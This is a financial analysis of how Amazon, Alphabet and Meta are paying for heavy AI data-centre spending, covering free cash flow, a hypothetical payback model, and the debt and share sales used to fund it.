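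Now suppose a company starts one of these sites in year 1, two in year 2, four in year 3, and eight in every year after that:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites started | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Spending | 4 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cash from customers, after running costs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 45 | 69 | 93 |
| Free cash flow | −4 | −14 | −25 | −47 | −59 | −35 | −11 | 13 |

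Every site is a good investment, yet the company runs a deficit for seven years. The deficit is largest in year 5, even though the number of new sites has stopped growing, because the company still has to equip the eight sites it started in year 4. By the end of year 7, it has needed $195 billion from other sources.

If the number of new sites had kept doubling, the deficit would have reached $91 billion in year 5 and $179 billion in year 6. The early sites would have paid back on schedule, but the deficit would still have grown because each year's new sites would have cost far more than the older ones brought in.

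There is a limit to how fast the company can expand without outside money. Suppose the number of sites it starts grows at a steady rate g each year. For every site it starts this year, it spends $4 billion, plus $6 billion on equipment for each of the slightly smaller number it started last year. Its income comes from the sites it started between two and seven years ago. Spending and income balance when:

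4 + 6/(1+g) = 3/(1+g)² + 3/(1+g)³ + … + 3/(1+g)⁷

The solution is a growth rate of about 17% a year, which is also the annual rate of return on a single site because the same equation defines both. If the company grows faster than its sites' rate of return, it needs outside money for as long as that growth continues.

Amazon is in a better position than this invented company because its shops, advertising and older data centres already generate cash, which lets it grow faster for a time. But that cash can't support a 72% annual increase in capex indefinitely, so Jassy's argument holds only if spending growth eventually slows.

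### Evidence for and against the argument

Demand for AWS is currently strong. Its sales growth rose from 17% in the second quarter of 2025 to 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026. 鲍 reported that its backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, had more than doubled in a year to $578 billion. The new capacity has not hurt profitability. Amazon's figures put the AWS operating margin at 38.7% in the third quarter, up from 34.6% a year earlier.

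AI still contributes a modest part of this revenue. In the second quarter, it accounted for more than $25 billion of AWS's $169 billion in annualised revenue. That is low compared with Amazon's spending, but Jassy expects AWS to earn much of the return on its 2026 capex in 2027 and 2028.

Amazon's results allow a rough check on the invented site's income of $3 billion a year for each $10 billion spent. Amazon's capex was $115.9 billion in the year to September 2025, and AWS's annualised revenue rose by $52 billion over the following year. To match the example, AWS would have to keep about 67 cents of each additional dollar after running costs but before depreciation. In the second quarter of 2026 it kept 39 cents after depreciation. Adding depreciation back raises that to at most 87 cents, the figure if all of Amazon's depreciation belonged to AWS. The example is therefore plausible, but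 the comparison is crude because some of the capex paid for warehouses and some replaced old equipment.

Jassy's condition for a recovery, that AWS revenue grow faster than capex, is still some way off. In the year to September 2026, capex grew by 82%, about twice as fast as AWS's third-quarter revenue. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it grows by 40% in 2027, capex would have to stay below $308 billion to grow more slowly. Even then, the deficit might not shrink, because AWS brings in only part of Amazon's cash. On the earlier assumption about operating cash flow, capex of $308 billion would produce a deficit of almost $80 billion.

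Amazon has recovered from negative free cash flow before. After it expanded its warehouses and delivery network during the pandemic, its free cash flow was -$9.1 billion in 2021 and -$11.6 billion in 2022. The 2022 deficit was about a quarter of operating cash flow, the same proportion as in the year to September 2026. Free cash flow rose to $21.4 billion in the year to September 2023 and $47.7 billion a year later, according to Amazon.

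The recovery supports Jassy's claim that a deficit can be temporary, but Amazon cut its capex in 2023. In the year to September 2024, operating cash flow rose by $41.0 billion and capex by only about $15 billion. Amazon plans another significant capex increase for 2027. Warehouses also stay useful much longer than AI chips, so Amazon could slow its building in 2023 without replacing most of what it had just bought.

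#### How long the chips keep earning

The hypothetical site makes most of its surplus in its last few years of service. If its equipment lasted four years instead of six, the site would bring in $12 billion before needing new servers, $2 billion more than it cost. If the equipment lasted three years, the site would bring in $9 billion, less than it cost. In 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development.

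A chip can also keep running but earn less. In his letter, Jassy says Trainium3, Amazon's latest AI chip, has 30% to 40% better price-performance than its predecessor. A customer could therefore get the same work done for about 23% to 29% less, which puts pressure on the price of older chips. If the site's income started at $3 billion a year and fell by 15% annually, it would total about $12.5 billion over six years. If it fell by 30% annually, the total would be $8.8 billion, less than the site cost.

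Shortages have so far protected older chips from this pressure. Trainium2 had largely sold out by April, and Jassy said in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. The shortage can eventually end without undermining his payback argument, as long as prices hold up for several years after each site opens.

Jassy also expects Trainium, Amazon's own chip, to save the company tens of billions of dollars of capex a year once it is in use at scale, compared with relying on other companies' chips. Higher memory prices, however, raise capex. If the hypothetical site cost 10% more and its income stayed the same, it would take four months longer to pay back.

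#### Whether customers can pay

Jassy wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial part of the capacity AWS was building with its 2026 capex, so Amazon was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch". OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion. Herrera reports that Anthropic has since promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

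These contracts reduce the risk that data centres will stand empty, but the remaining risk is concentrated in two young companies. If AWS's backlog includes both commitments in full, they make up more than a third of it. Anthropic has committed to pay its computing suppliers at least $389.9 billion in total. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI each reportedly had annualised revenue approaching $30 billion. Both will have to keep growing quickly to meet their commitments.

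Amazon's investments add to this exposure. Some of the money Anthropic spends at AWS may have come from Amazon. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose both a major customer and much of the value of its stake, just when it might want to sell that stake to raise cash.

### How investors reacted

Investors strongly disliked the $200 billion plan in February, and Amazon's share price had not fully recovered when Jassy's letter came out in April, according to The Daily Upside. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) noted that revenue and operating income in the July results beat analysts' forecasts. However, Amazon raised its spending plan by $20 billion on the same day.

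In October, Amazon's shares initially fell 5% in after-hours trading, according to Herrera, or 7%, according to D'Innocenzio. The cash outflow was one reason, but total revenue and profit had also missed expectations. Advertising sales growth slowed to 12% from 26% in the previous quarter, partly because Amazon had held Prime Day earlier in the year. For the Christmas quarter, the company forecast operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, less than analysts had predicted. Weakness in shopping and advertising now matters more because those businesses help pay for the data centres until they can cover their own costs.

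## Alphabet: from buying back shares to selling them

Alphabet, unlike Amazon, had share buybacks to cut. It spent $28.3 billion on them in the first half of 2025. The first quarter of 2026 was its first without buybacks since the programme began in 2015, the Financial Times reported, and it bought back no shares in the next two quarters either. In June it began selling new shares. It also borrowed more, raising its long-term debt from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion in nine months.

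### How the surplus disappeared

In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's operations generated about twice as much cash as it spent on property and equipment. Rijo gives the capex for each quarter since then. The other columns follow from Alphabet's reported totals, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex growth over a year | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
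| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 83% | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 95% | 24.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 107% | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | 100% | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 114% | −9.1 |

Capex rose every quarter, from 23.4% of revenue to 40.3%. Operating cash flow ended the period lower than it started, although over the first nine months of 2026 it was 13% higher than a year earlier.

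Alphabet's free cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026 fell 73%, to $19.7 billion. It was positive only because the period included $24.5 billion from the last quarter of 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, free cash flow was negative $4.8 billion.

Alphabet's unchanged capital spending plan for 2026 leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than it spent in the third. Spending rose by 28%, 26% and 14% in the last three quarters, so the low end looks more likely.

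Alphabet also expects capex to "increase significantly" in 2027. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, will give details with the fourth-quarter results, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she reiterated a plan to spend more than $300 billion. That figure does not appear in her remarks as Fitzgerald quotes them, so it may be an outside estimate.

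### Where the third quarter's cash went

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.6 billion, while its operating cash flow fell 13%, to $42.3 billion. The route from profit to free cash flow shows where the two parted, in billions of dollars:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Add back losses on securities | +9.0 |
| Add back depreciation | +8.4 |
| Add back pay in shares | +8.6 |
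| Deferred taxes and other adjustments | +7.2 |
| Cash flow before changes in assets and liabilities | 59.7 |
| Changes in assets and liabilities | −17.4 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 |
| Capex | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 |

A year earlier, changes in assets and liabilities had added $3.8 billion, so their effect on cash flow differed by $21.2 billion between the two quarters. Excluding those changes, cash flow rose by about a third, from $44.6 billion to $59.7 billion.

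Fines distort this comparison. Alphabet's year-earlier profit, for the third quarter of 2025, was unusually low because it included a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine. Alphabet paid no cash, because it gave bank guarantees while it appealed. In the latest quarter, it took a $1.0 billion charge for two more European fines, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Without these charges, operating income would have grown by about 20% rather than 30%.

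#### What absorbed the $17.4 billion

The changes break down as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Item | Effect on cash |
|---|---|
| Other assets | −7.8 |
| Unpaid customer bills | −3.9 |
| Income taxes | −3.7 |
| Inventory | −3.2 |
| Accrued expenses and other liabilities | −1.2 |
| Bills owed to suppliers | −0.2 |
| Payments from customers in advance | +2.6 |
| Total | −17.4 |

The inventory is mainly TPUs. Alphabet counts the cost of chips it installs in its own data centres as capex, but the cost of chips it builds for sale goes into inventory and reduces operating cash flow. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September.

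Suppose Alphabet builds a TPU system for $100 million in September and delivers it in November for $150 million, and the customer pays in January. Leaving out tax, the effects in millions of dollars are:

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Change in inventory | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Change in unpaid customer bills | 0 | −150 | +150 |
| Operating cash flow | −100 | 0 | +150 |

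The sale is profitable, but Alphabet waits about four months to recover the money it spent. If it builds more systems every quarter, it keeps paying for new ones before it has collected payment for the old ones.

The European Commission imposed the fine in 2018 over contracts for distributing Google's Android phone software, so it had nothing to do with AI. Alphabet lost its last appeal in July 2026 and paid $5.2 billion, including interest, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The payment falls under accrued expenses, which would have added about $4 billion to cash without it.

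#### How much the drain excuses

Without the $17.4 billion drain, third-quarter free cash flow would have been about +$8.4 billion. Ashkenazi told investors that capex drove the deficit, and that the TPU inventory and the fine also affected it. Adding back only the inventory and the fine, which together came to $8.4 billion, leaves free cash flow at about −$0.6 billion.

The fine is the easiest item to excuse because Alphabet will not pay it again, but the company may still owe about $12 billion in other fines and settlements. It had set aside $17.4 billion for these at the end of June, before this payment. It is contesting some of the cases and may never have to pay the full amount.

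The tax item also looks temporary. Excluding deferred taxes, Alphabet paid $8.3 billion less tax in the first half of the year than it recorded as an expense, and part of that gap reversed in the third quarter.

Alphabet will recover the cash tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills when it sells the chips and customers pay, but both balances will probably keep rising while sales are growing quickly. "Other assets" is the largest item and the hardest to judge, since it combines many kinds of spending. If it includes advance payments for data centre components, those payments are part of the same building programme as the capex.

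Changes in assets and liabilities had also used cash before the third quarter. They absorbed $30.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.1 billion in the same months of 2025.

Without these changes, free cash flow would still have fallen 60%, from $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $8.4 billion a year later. If cash flow before the changes stays at $59.7 billion in the fourth quarter, the capex plan will produce a deficit of $3 billion to $13 billion even if the changes drain no cash.

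### How Alphabet filled the gap

Alphabet stopped buying back shares before its free cash flow turned negative. In the first quarter of 2026, its free cash flow was $10.1 billion, about four times what it paid in dividends. But in March it bought Wiz, a cloud security company, for $29.5 billion and Intersect, an energy developer, for $5.9 billion. Wiz alone cost slightly more than six months of buybacks at the 2025 pace.

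Alphabet's cash flow statement for the first half shows how much of its fundraising went to purposes other than data centres. The amounts are in billions of dollars, and small differences come from rounding:

| Source of cash | Amount | Use of cash | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 84.9 | Property and equipment | 80.6 |
| New debt, after repayments | 51.0 | Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| New common shares | 30.5 | Stakes in private companies, after sales | 20.4 |
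| New preferred shares | 19.1 | Payments connected with employees' shares | 12.1 |
| Stakes sold in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Other | 2.2 |
| | | Added to cash and securities | 35.0 |
| Total | 189.2 | Total | 189.2 |

Alphabet's operating cash flow exceeded its capital spending by $4.3 billion, but the company still raised about $100 billion by borrowing and selling shares. It spent more than half of that on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, and kept about a third in reserve.

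Alphabet's reserve of cash and marketable securities grew by much more than $35 billion, from $126.8 billion to $242.5 billion. The other $81 billion or so of the increase must have come mainly from rising share prices and from stakes that Alphabet reclassified as marketable. It could sell these holdings to pay for data centres, but their value can drop quickly. In the third quarter, it recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its equity investments.

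#### Bonds in six currencies

Alphabet sold bonds in February, May and August. By the start of June, it had borrowed in six currencies:

| Currency | Amount | Value in June, billions of dollars | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0 billion | 20.0 | 15 years |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | 7.3 | 31 years |
| Swiss franc | CHF 3.1 billion | 3.8 | 10 years |
| Euro | €9.0 billion | 10.2 | 13 years |
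| Canadian dollar | C$8.5 billion | 6.0 | 15 years |
| Japanese yen | ¥576.5 billion | 3.6 | 8 years |

The first three sales took place in the first quarter and the others in the second. One of the sterling bonds matures in 2126. Alphabet issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, including the August sale.

Most of this debt will outlast the equipment it helps to buy. Ashkenazi said about 65% of third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. However, Alphabet's operations produced about $180 billion in cash in the year to September, more than its $125.1 billion of long-term debt.

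#### The June share sale

On 1 June, Alphabet announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares. The plan consisted of $30 billion in public offerings, $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and up to $40 billion of shares that Alphabet could sell gradually on the stock market. Investors wanted more shares than Alphabet had offered, so it increased the public offerings to about $35 billion, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). That brought the total to about $85 billion. The banks then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to about $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026).

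The public part was the largest sale of new shares by an already listed US company, according to data in Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*. Yet Alphabet received only about $49.5 billion in June, because the gradual sales had not begun. The money came in three parts:

| Part | Proceeds, billions of dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Common shares sold to the public | 20.5 | 58 million shares at $355.20 (Class A) and $351.80 (Class C) |
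| Common shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 28 million shares at $351.81 (Class A) and $348.20 (Class C) |
| Mandatory convertible preferred shares | 19.0 | 6.25% annual dividend until conversion in May 2029 |

Class A shares have votes, unlike Class C shares. Berkshire paid about 1% less than the public, based on the prices in the Miami Herald.

The preferred shares work partly like a bond and partly like common stock. Each has a face value of $1,000 and pays $62.50 a year, in cash or in shares. In May 2029, each one turns into common shares, and the number depends on the price at the time. For the series linked to Class A shares, the rule is:

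- If the share price is below about $355, the holder receives 2.816 shares and bears the loss.
- If it is between about $355 and $444, the holder receives $1,000 worth of shares.
- If it is above $444, the holder receives 2.252 shares and gains from any further rise.

Alphabet never has to repay the $19 billion in cash, but the dividend costs it about $1.2 billion a year until 2029. It also paid $1.0 billion for options that will offset some of the dilution if its share price rises.

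The dilution from the June sale is small. The new common shares increased the share count by about 0.7%, and the preferred shares will add at most about another 0.5%. The timing also favoured existing shareholders. Alphabet bought back 164 million shares in the first half of 2025 at an average of about $174, then sold 86 million in June 2026 at about twice that price.

#### Selling shares to pay employees' taxes

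Alphabet says it intends to use the proceeds of its $40 billion programme of gradual sales for a different purpose, "primarily" to pay the tax on employees' share awards. Like Meta, it withholds part of the awards and pays the tax in cash.

Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* therefore treats $30 billion of the programme as an administrative change and the other $50 billion as the number that matters to investors. That is a reasonable description of the purpose, but the change still leaves shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Alphabet used to cover the tax from its own cash, and the withheld shares never reached the market. Now it sells new shares to raise the same cash. Free cash flow excludes the tax payments, so Alphabet needs more outside money than its free cash outflow suggests.

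Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) reported that these sales would begin in the third quarter. They almost certainly account for most or all of the $12.4 billion Alphabet raised from new shares that quarter. In the first half, payments connected with employees' shares averaged about $6 billion a quarter. If those payments stayed near that level, they left roughly half of the new money for other uses.

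Alphabet raised a total of $41.1 billion in the third quarter, far more than it immediately needed to cover a free cash outflow of $9.1 billion and dividends of about $3 billion.

#### Why it kept the dividend

Alphabet raised its quarterly dividend by 5% in April, from $0.21 to $0.22 a share, and declared the same amount again in July. The dividend costs about $2.7 billion a quarter, so stopping it would have covered less than a third of the third-quarter deficit, and investors generally take a dividend cut as a sign of trouble. Buybacks cost about $14 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025, and a company can suspend them without missing a payment that investors expect. Alphabet still has board approval to buy back $69.5 billion of shares, with no expiry date.

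Management describes the mix of operating cash, debt and new shares as balanced. Alphabet could have drawn on its reserves and sold fewer shares, at least for a time. But selling in June, while the share price was high and the deficits were still small, reduced the risk of having to raise money later on worse terms. Seven weeks after the sale, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. That $15 billion increase would use up almost half of the money raised from common shares.

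### Why the shares fell in October

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.64% to close at $283.82 on 29 October, the day after the third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of the loss in market value during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. The closing price was about 20% below what public investors had paid for Class A shares in June.

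Investors had at least three reasons to sell: Search revenue, profit and cash flow all disappointed them.

#### Search revenue

Search revenue grew by 12%, after 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Analysts had expected 15%, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The shortfall was about $1.7 billion, or a little over 1% of Alphabet's quarterly revenue.

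Rijo found that paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, while the average price per click rose 4% in both periods. Together, these increases imply that revenue from those clicks grew about 12% in the quarter and 15% over the nine months. The slowdown therefore came from slower growth in clicks.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. But Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that AI Mode, its conversational form of search, earned less from advertising and held back growth. He did not say by how much. Investors worry that AI answers will keep replacing the results pages that carry most of Google's ads. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that investors needed to see Search growth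 speed up.

#### Profit

Earnings were $2.12 a share, about 90 cents less than analysts expected. The paper loss on investments accounted for 55 cents of the shortfall. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, called the loss "accounting noise" and attributed it to Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX. It followed a much larger gain in the second quarter, when stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic produced 69% of Alphabet's record $112 billion profit, according to Fortune (2026).

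The shortfall in operating income is harder to dismiss. Analysts had expected $43.2 billion, and Alphabet reported $40.6 billion. The $1.0 billion charge for European fines may explain part of the difference. But operating income also fell slightly from the second quarter, even though revenue grew by $7.8 billion.

Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Wheatley that AI spending had begun to reduce profit as well as cash flow, and that the pressure would grow as depreciation rose. Depreciation was up $2.8 billion, or 49%, from a year earlier. At the end of June, Alphabet had another $122.8 billion of property and equipment that was not yet in service, which it will start to depreciate only when it begins using it. If servers made up 65% of third-quarter capex, those servers will add about $1.4 billion to depreciation each quarter for six years.

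#### Cash flow

Free cash flow was almost $12 billion below the $2.7 billion analysts had expected, even though capex was $51.4 billion, less than the $55.1 billion they had forecast. Their two forecasts together imply operating cash flow of about $57.8 billion, but the actual figure was $42.3 billion. Alphabet generated $59.7 billion before changes in assets and liabilities, so those changes are large enough to explain the whole shortfall, though the two forecasts may come from different groups of analysts.

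In the first nine months of the year, Alphabet's operating cash flow still equalled 96% of its capex. Lango's view that investors were punishing the company for using shareholders' money instead of its own cash therefore exaggerates how far its funding had shifted.

#### Which mattered most

No one can divide the 12.64% fall exactly among these causes, but July offers a rough comparison. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% that month after it reported its first negative free cash flow and raised its spending plan. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Search revenue had still grown 17% that quarter and cloud revenue 82%. Concern about cash alone could therefore cause a large fall. The October fall was almost twice as big, and the main new disappointments were weaker Search and operating income.

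The $9 billion deficit is also far smaller than the loss of roughly $500 billion in market value, so investors were probably lowering their expectations for many years ahead. Slower Search growth would justify that more easily than late customer payments or a fine, because Search helps pay for the data centres.

### The case for the spending

Revenue at Google Cloud, which sells computing power and software to other companies, rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported. Since the first quarter, revenue growth had accelerated from 63%, and the operating margin had widened from 33% to 36.2% even as depreciation rose. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, wrote that the cloud result mattered more than the weak Search number.

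In June, Pichai told investors that demand for Alphabet's AI services was "meaningfully exceeding our available supply". Alphabet was selling shares at the time, so his account is hardly neutral, but the contracts support it. Google Cloud's backlog had reached $462 billion in March, and Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years. By the end of September, Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion, including a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Alphabet has made commitments of its own to meet this demand, including $924 billion of future purchases.

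Alphabet does better than Amazon on the same comparison. It spent about $78 billion on capex in the year to September 2025, and Cloud's annualised revenue rose by about $62 billion over the following year. That is about $8 of new annual revenue for every $10 of capex, compared with $4.50 at AWS. The difference is partly due to sales of TPU systems, which bring in revenue without using Alphabet's data centres. But much of Alphabet's capex supports Search and its Gemini AI models, whose revenue this comparison leaves out.

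Cloud does not yet earn enough to pay for the building programme. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion of operating income in the third quarter, three and a half times as much as Cloud. But Cloud accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in Alphabet's total operating income over the year.

Selling TPUs could help Alphabet's cash flow sooner than renting out computing power does. Alphabet takes several years to earn back the cost of a chip in its own data centre, but receives cash within months for a chip it sells. The customer also pays for the building and electricity. For now, building up chip inventory reduces free cash flow. Once that inventory stops growing, each sale should bring in more cash than Alphabet spends replacing the chips sold.

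## Meta: paused buybacks, borrowing and data centre partnerships

Amazon and Alphabet can rent their new data centres to other companies. Meta has no cloud business, as the Financial Times pointed out in May 2026, so its spending has to pay off mainly through advertising and its own AI products. Meta stopped buying back shares in late 2025, a few months before Alphabet did. Since then it has borrowed, cut jobs, brought outside investors into its data centres and prepared to sell non-voting shares.

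### Where the return has to come from

Meta still had no sizeable cloud business in late 2026. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The other $1.5 billion, equal to about 5% of Google Cloud's revenue, came from everything else Meta sells, including virtual-reality headsets. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July that AI was opening up "entirely new enterprise opportunities", so this may change.

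For now, Meta is a customer of the cloud companies. In its first cost forecast for the year, Meta (2026) listed payments for other companies' cloud capacity among the infrastructure costs that would drive most of the increase. These payments are operating expenses, so they reduce operating cash flow and are not included in capex.

The clearest return so far is in advertising, where AI helps Meta choose which posts and ads each person sees. In the second quarter, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. But its costs are growing faster than its revenue. In the third quarter, revenue rose $13.4 billion from a year earlier, while costs rose $11.0 billion, excluding a large legal charge. Meta therefore kept about 18 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating profit, compared with 40 cents of every dollar of revenue a year earlier.

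Meta's own AI products bring in little revenue so far. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada opened accounts for its new AI product, Muse, in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). If all of them paid $20 a month, Muse would bring in $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Meta's planned 2026 capex. Muse also takes a lot of computing power to run, but Meta told investors that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that the product will be profitable once its revenue reaches scale. In the spring, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each product would grow.

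Meta's lack of a cloud business would matter most if it built too much data centre capacity. Amazon could offer spare capacity to its existing cloud customers, perhaps at a lower price. Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that in that case the company would slow construction and grow into what it had built. That would save cash, but the idle data centres would earn nothing in the meantime.

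### The third quarter

金融界's *自由现金流转负，Meta仍继续押注AI，市场为何没有选择抛售？* (2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter for the first time since 2012. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars and uses Meta's definition of capex, which includes principal payments on finance leases.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
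| Q1 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Operating cash flow hardly changed during 2026, so the swing from a $12.4 billion surplus to a deficit came entirely from higher capex. Compared with a year earlier, operating cash flow was up 9% and capex was up 80%.

The deficit would have been $8.3 billion if Meta had spent the roughly $41.1 billion on capex that analysts expected. Cash flow in the first half of the year also benefited from a $7.0 billion rise in Meta's unpaid bills, from $8.9 billion to $15.9 billion. The part that belongs to day-to-day operations fell slightly, so nearly all of the increase must be for buildings and equipment that Meta had received but not yet paid for. Low taxes helped too, with Meta paying $2.0 billion of income tax in cash on a pre-tax profit of $40.5 billion.

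In October, Meta forecast capex of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, which left $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter. It expects the holiday season to lift revenue 13% to 18% above the third quarter's level. Even if operating cash flow rose by more than that, to $40 billion, capex would exceed it by $9 billion to $19 billion.

#### The litigation charge

Meta's operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13.0 billion, mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge for an August settlement with US state attorneys general over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

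The charge probably had little effect on free cash flow. Meta recorded the cost at once but will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, with the total depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Spread evenly, the payments would be about $450 million a quarter.

Meta's accounts also suggest that it had not yet paid most of the charge. Third-quarter net income was $9.9 billion. Adding back $14.0 billion for depreciation and share-based pay, the second-quarter figure, gives $23.9 billion. Operating cash flow was $8.9 billion higher than that. A $9.9 billion expense that Meta had booked but not paid would roughly explain the difference, though taxes and working capital also play a part.

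Legal costs could take much more cash later. On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal, almost twelve times the third-quarter deficit. Meta plans to appeal. Its finance chief, Susan Li, warned of further legal risks, including more trials over young users, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

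### How Meta covered its spending

Meta bought back $22.9 billion of its shares in the first half of 2025 and $3.2 billion in the third quarter (Meta, 2025). These purchases account for the full year's $26 billion, so the pause in buybacks began in the fourth quarter. By May 2026 it was Meta's longest pause since its first buyback in 2017, and it continued through the second quarter of 2026.

The pause in buybacks covered Meta's increase in capex in the first half of 2026. Compared with the first half of 2025, Meta spent $22.9 billion less on buybacks and $20.2 billion more on capex. The pause frees little extra cash in the second half, when capex is rising fastest, because Meta spent only $3 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. Meta has kept its dividend, which costs about $1.35 billion a quarter.

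Meta then turned to debt, issuing $55 billion in the six months to May, the Financial Times reported. It raised about $25 billion of this in the second quarter and none in the first, which leaves about $30 billion for late 2025. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion in December to $83.7 billion in June, though it still held more than that in cash and marketable securities.

Meta could have paid for its first-half capex without the second-quarter loan. Its free cash flow in the first half was $13.2 billion, of which it spent $11.4 billion on dividends and taxes on employees' share awards. Most of the borrowed money went into reserves. Some may have gone into restricted cash, which Meta has set aside for particular purposes. Restricted cash rose from $3.2 billion to $13.8 billion and is not included in the reserves Meta reports.

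That reserve was $90.3 billion in June and a little over $82 billion in September, according to Phillips. If the dividend and taxes on share awards stayed at their second-quarter levels, they and the deficit would have used about $8 billion, which matches the fall. Meta therefore probably borrowed little over the summer. Without new borrowing, the fourth-quarter deficits estimated above, another dividend and similar taxes on share awards would reduce the reserve to between $57 billion and $67 billion by year-end.

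Job cuts make less difference. In May, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, at a cost of $1.2 billion in severance. If each job had cost $400,000 a year in cash, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, about 5% of the increase in capex between 2025 and 2026. Other costs are rising by much more than that. Research and development cost $21.7 billion in the second quarter, 67% more than a year earlier. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality business, lost $8.6 billion in the first half of the year. Meta is moving investment from Reality Labs to AI, which does not reduce its total spending.

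### Shares without votes

In May, Meta's managers presented the board with three scenarios. These implied that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from outside within several years, and might have to start that autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

Selling ordinary shares would weaken Zuckerberg's control. He owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). This is because his Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares carry one. Zuckerberg told a special committee of the board that he would not support a significant share sale that reduced his voting power, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

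After eight months and 33 meetings, the committee settled on a new non-voting Class C share. Every shareholder will receive one for each Class A or Class B share they own. The distribution raises no money, because shareholders will own the same part of Meta through twice as many shares. But it creates a public market in which Meta can later sell more Class C shares for cash.

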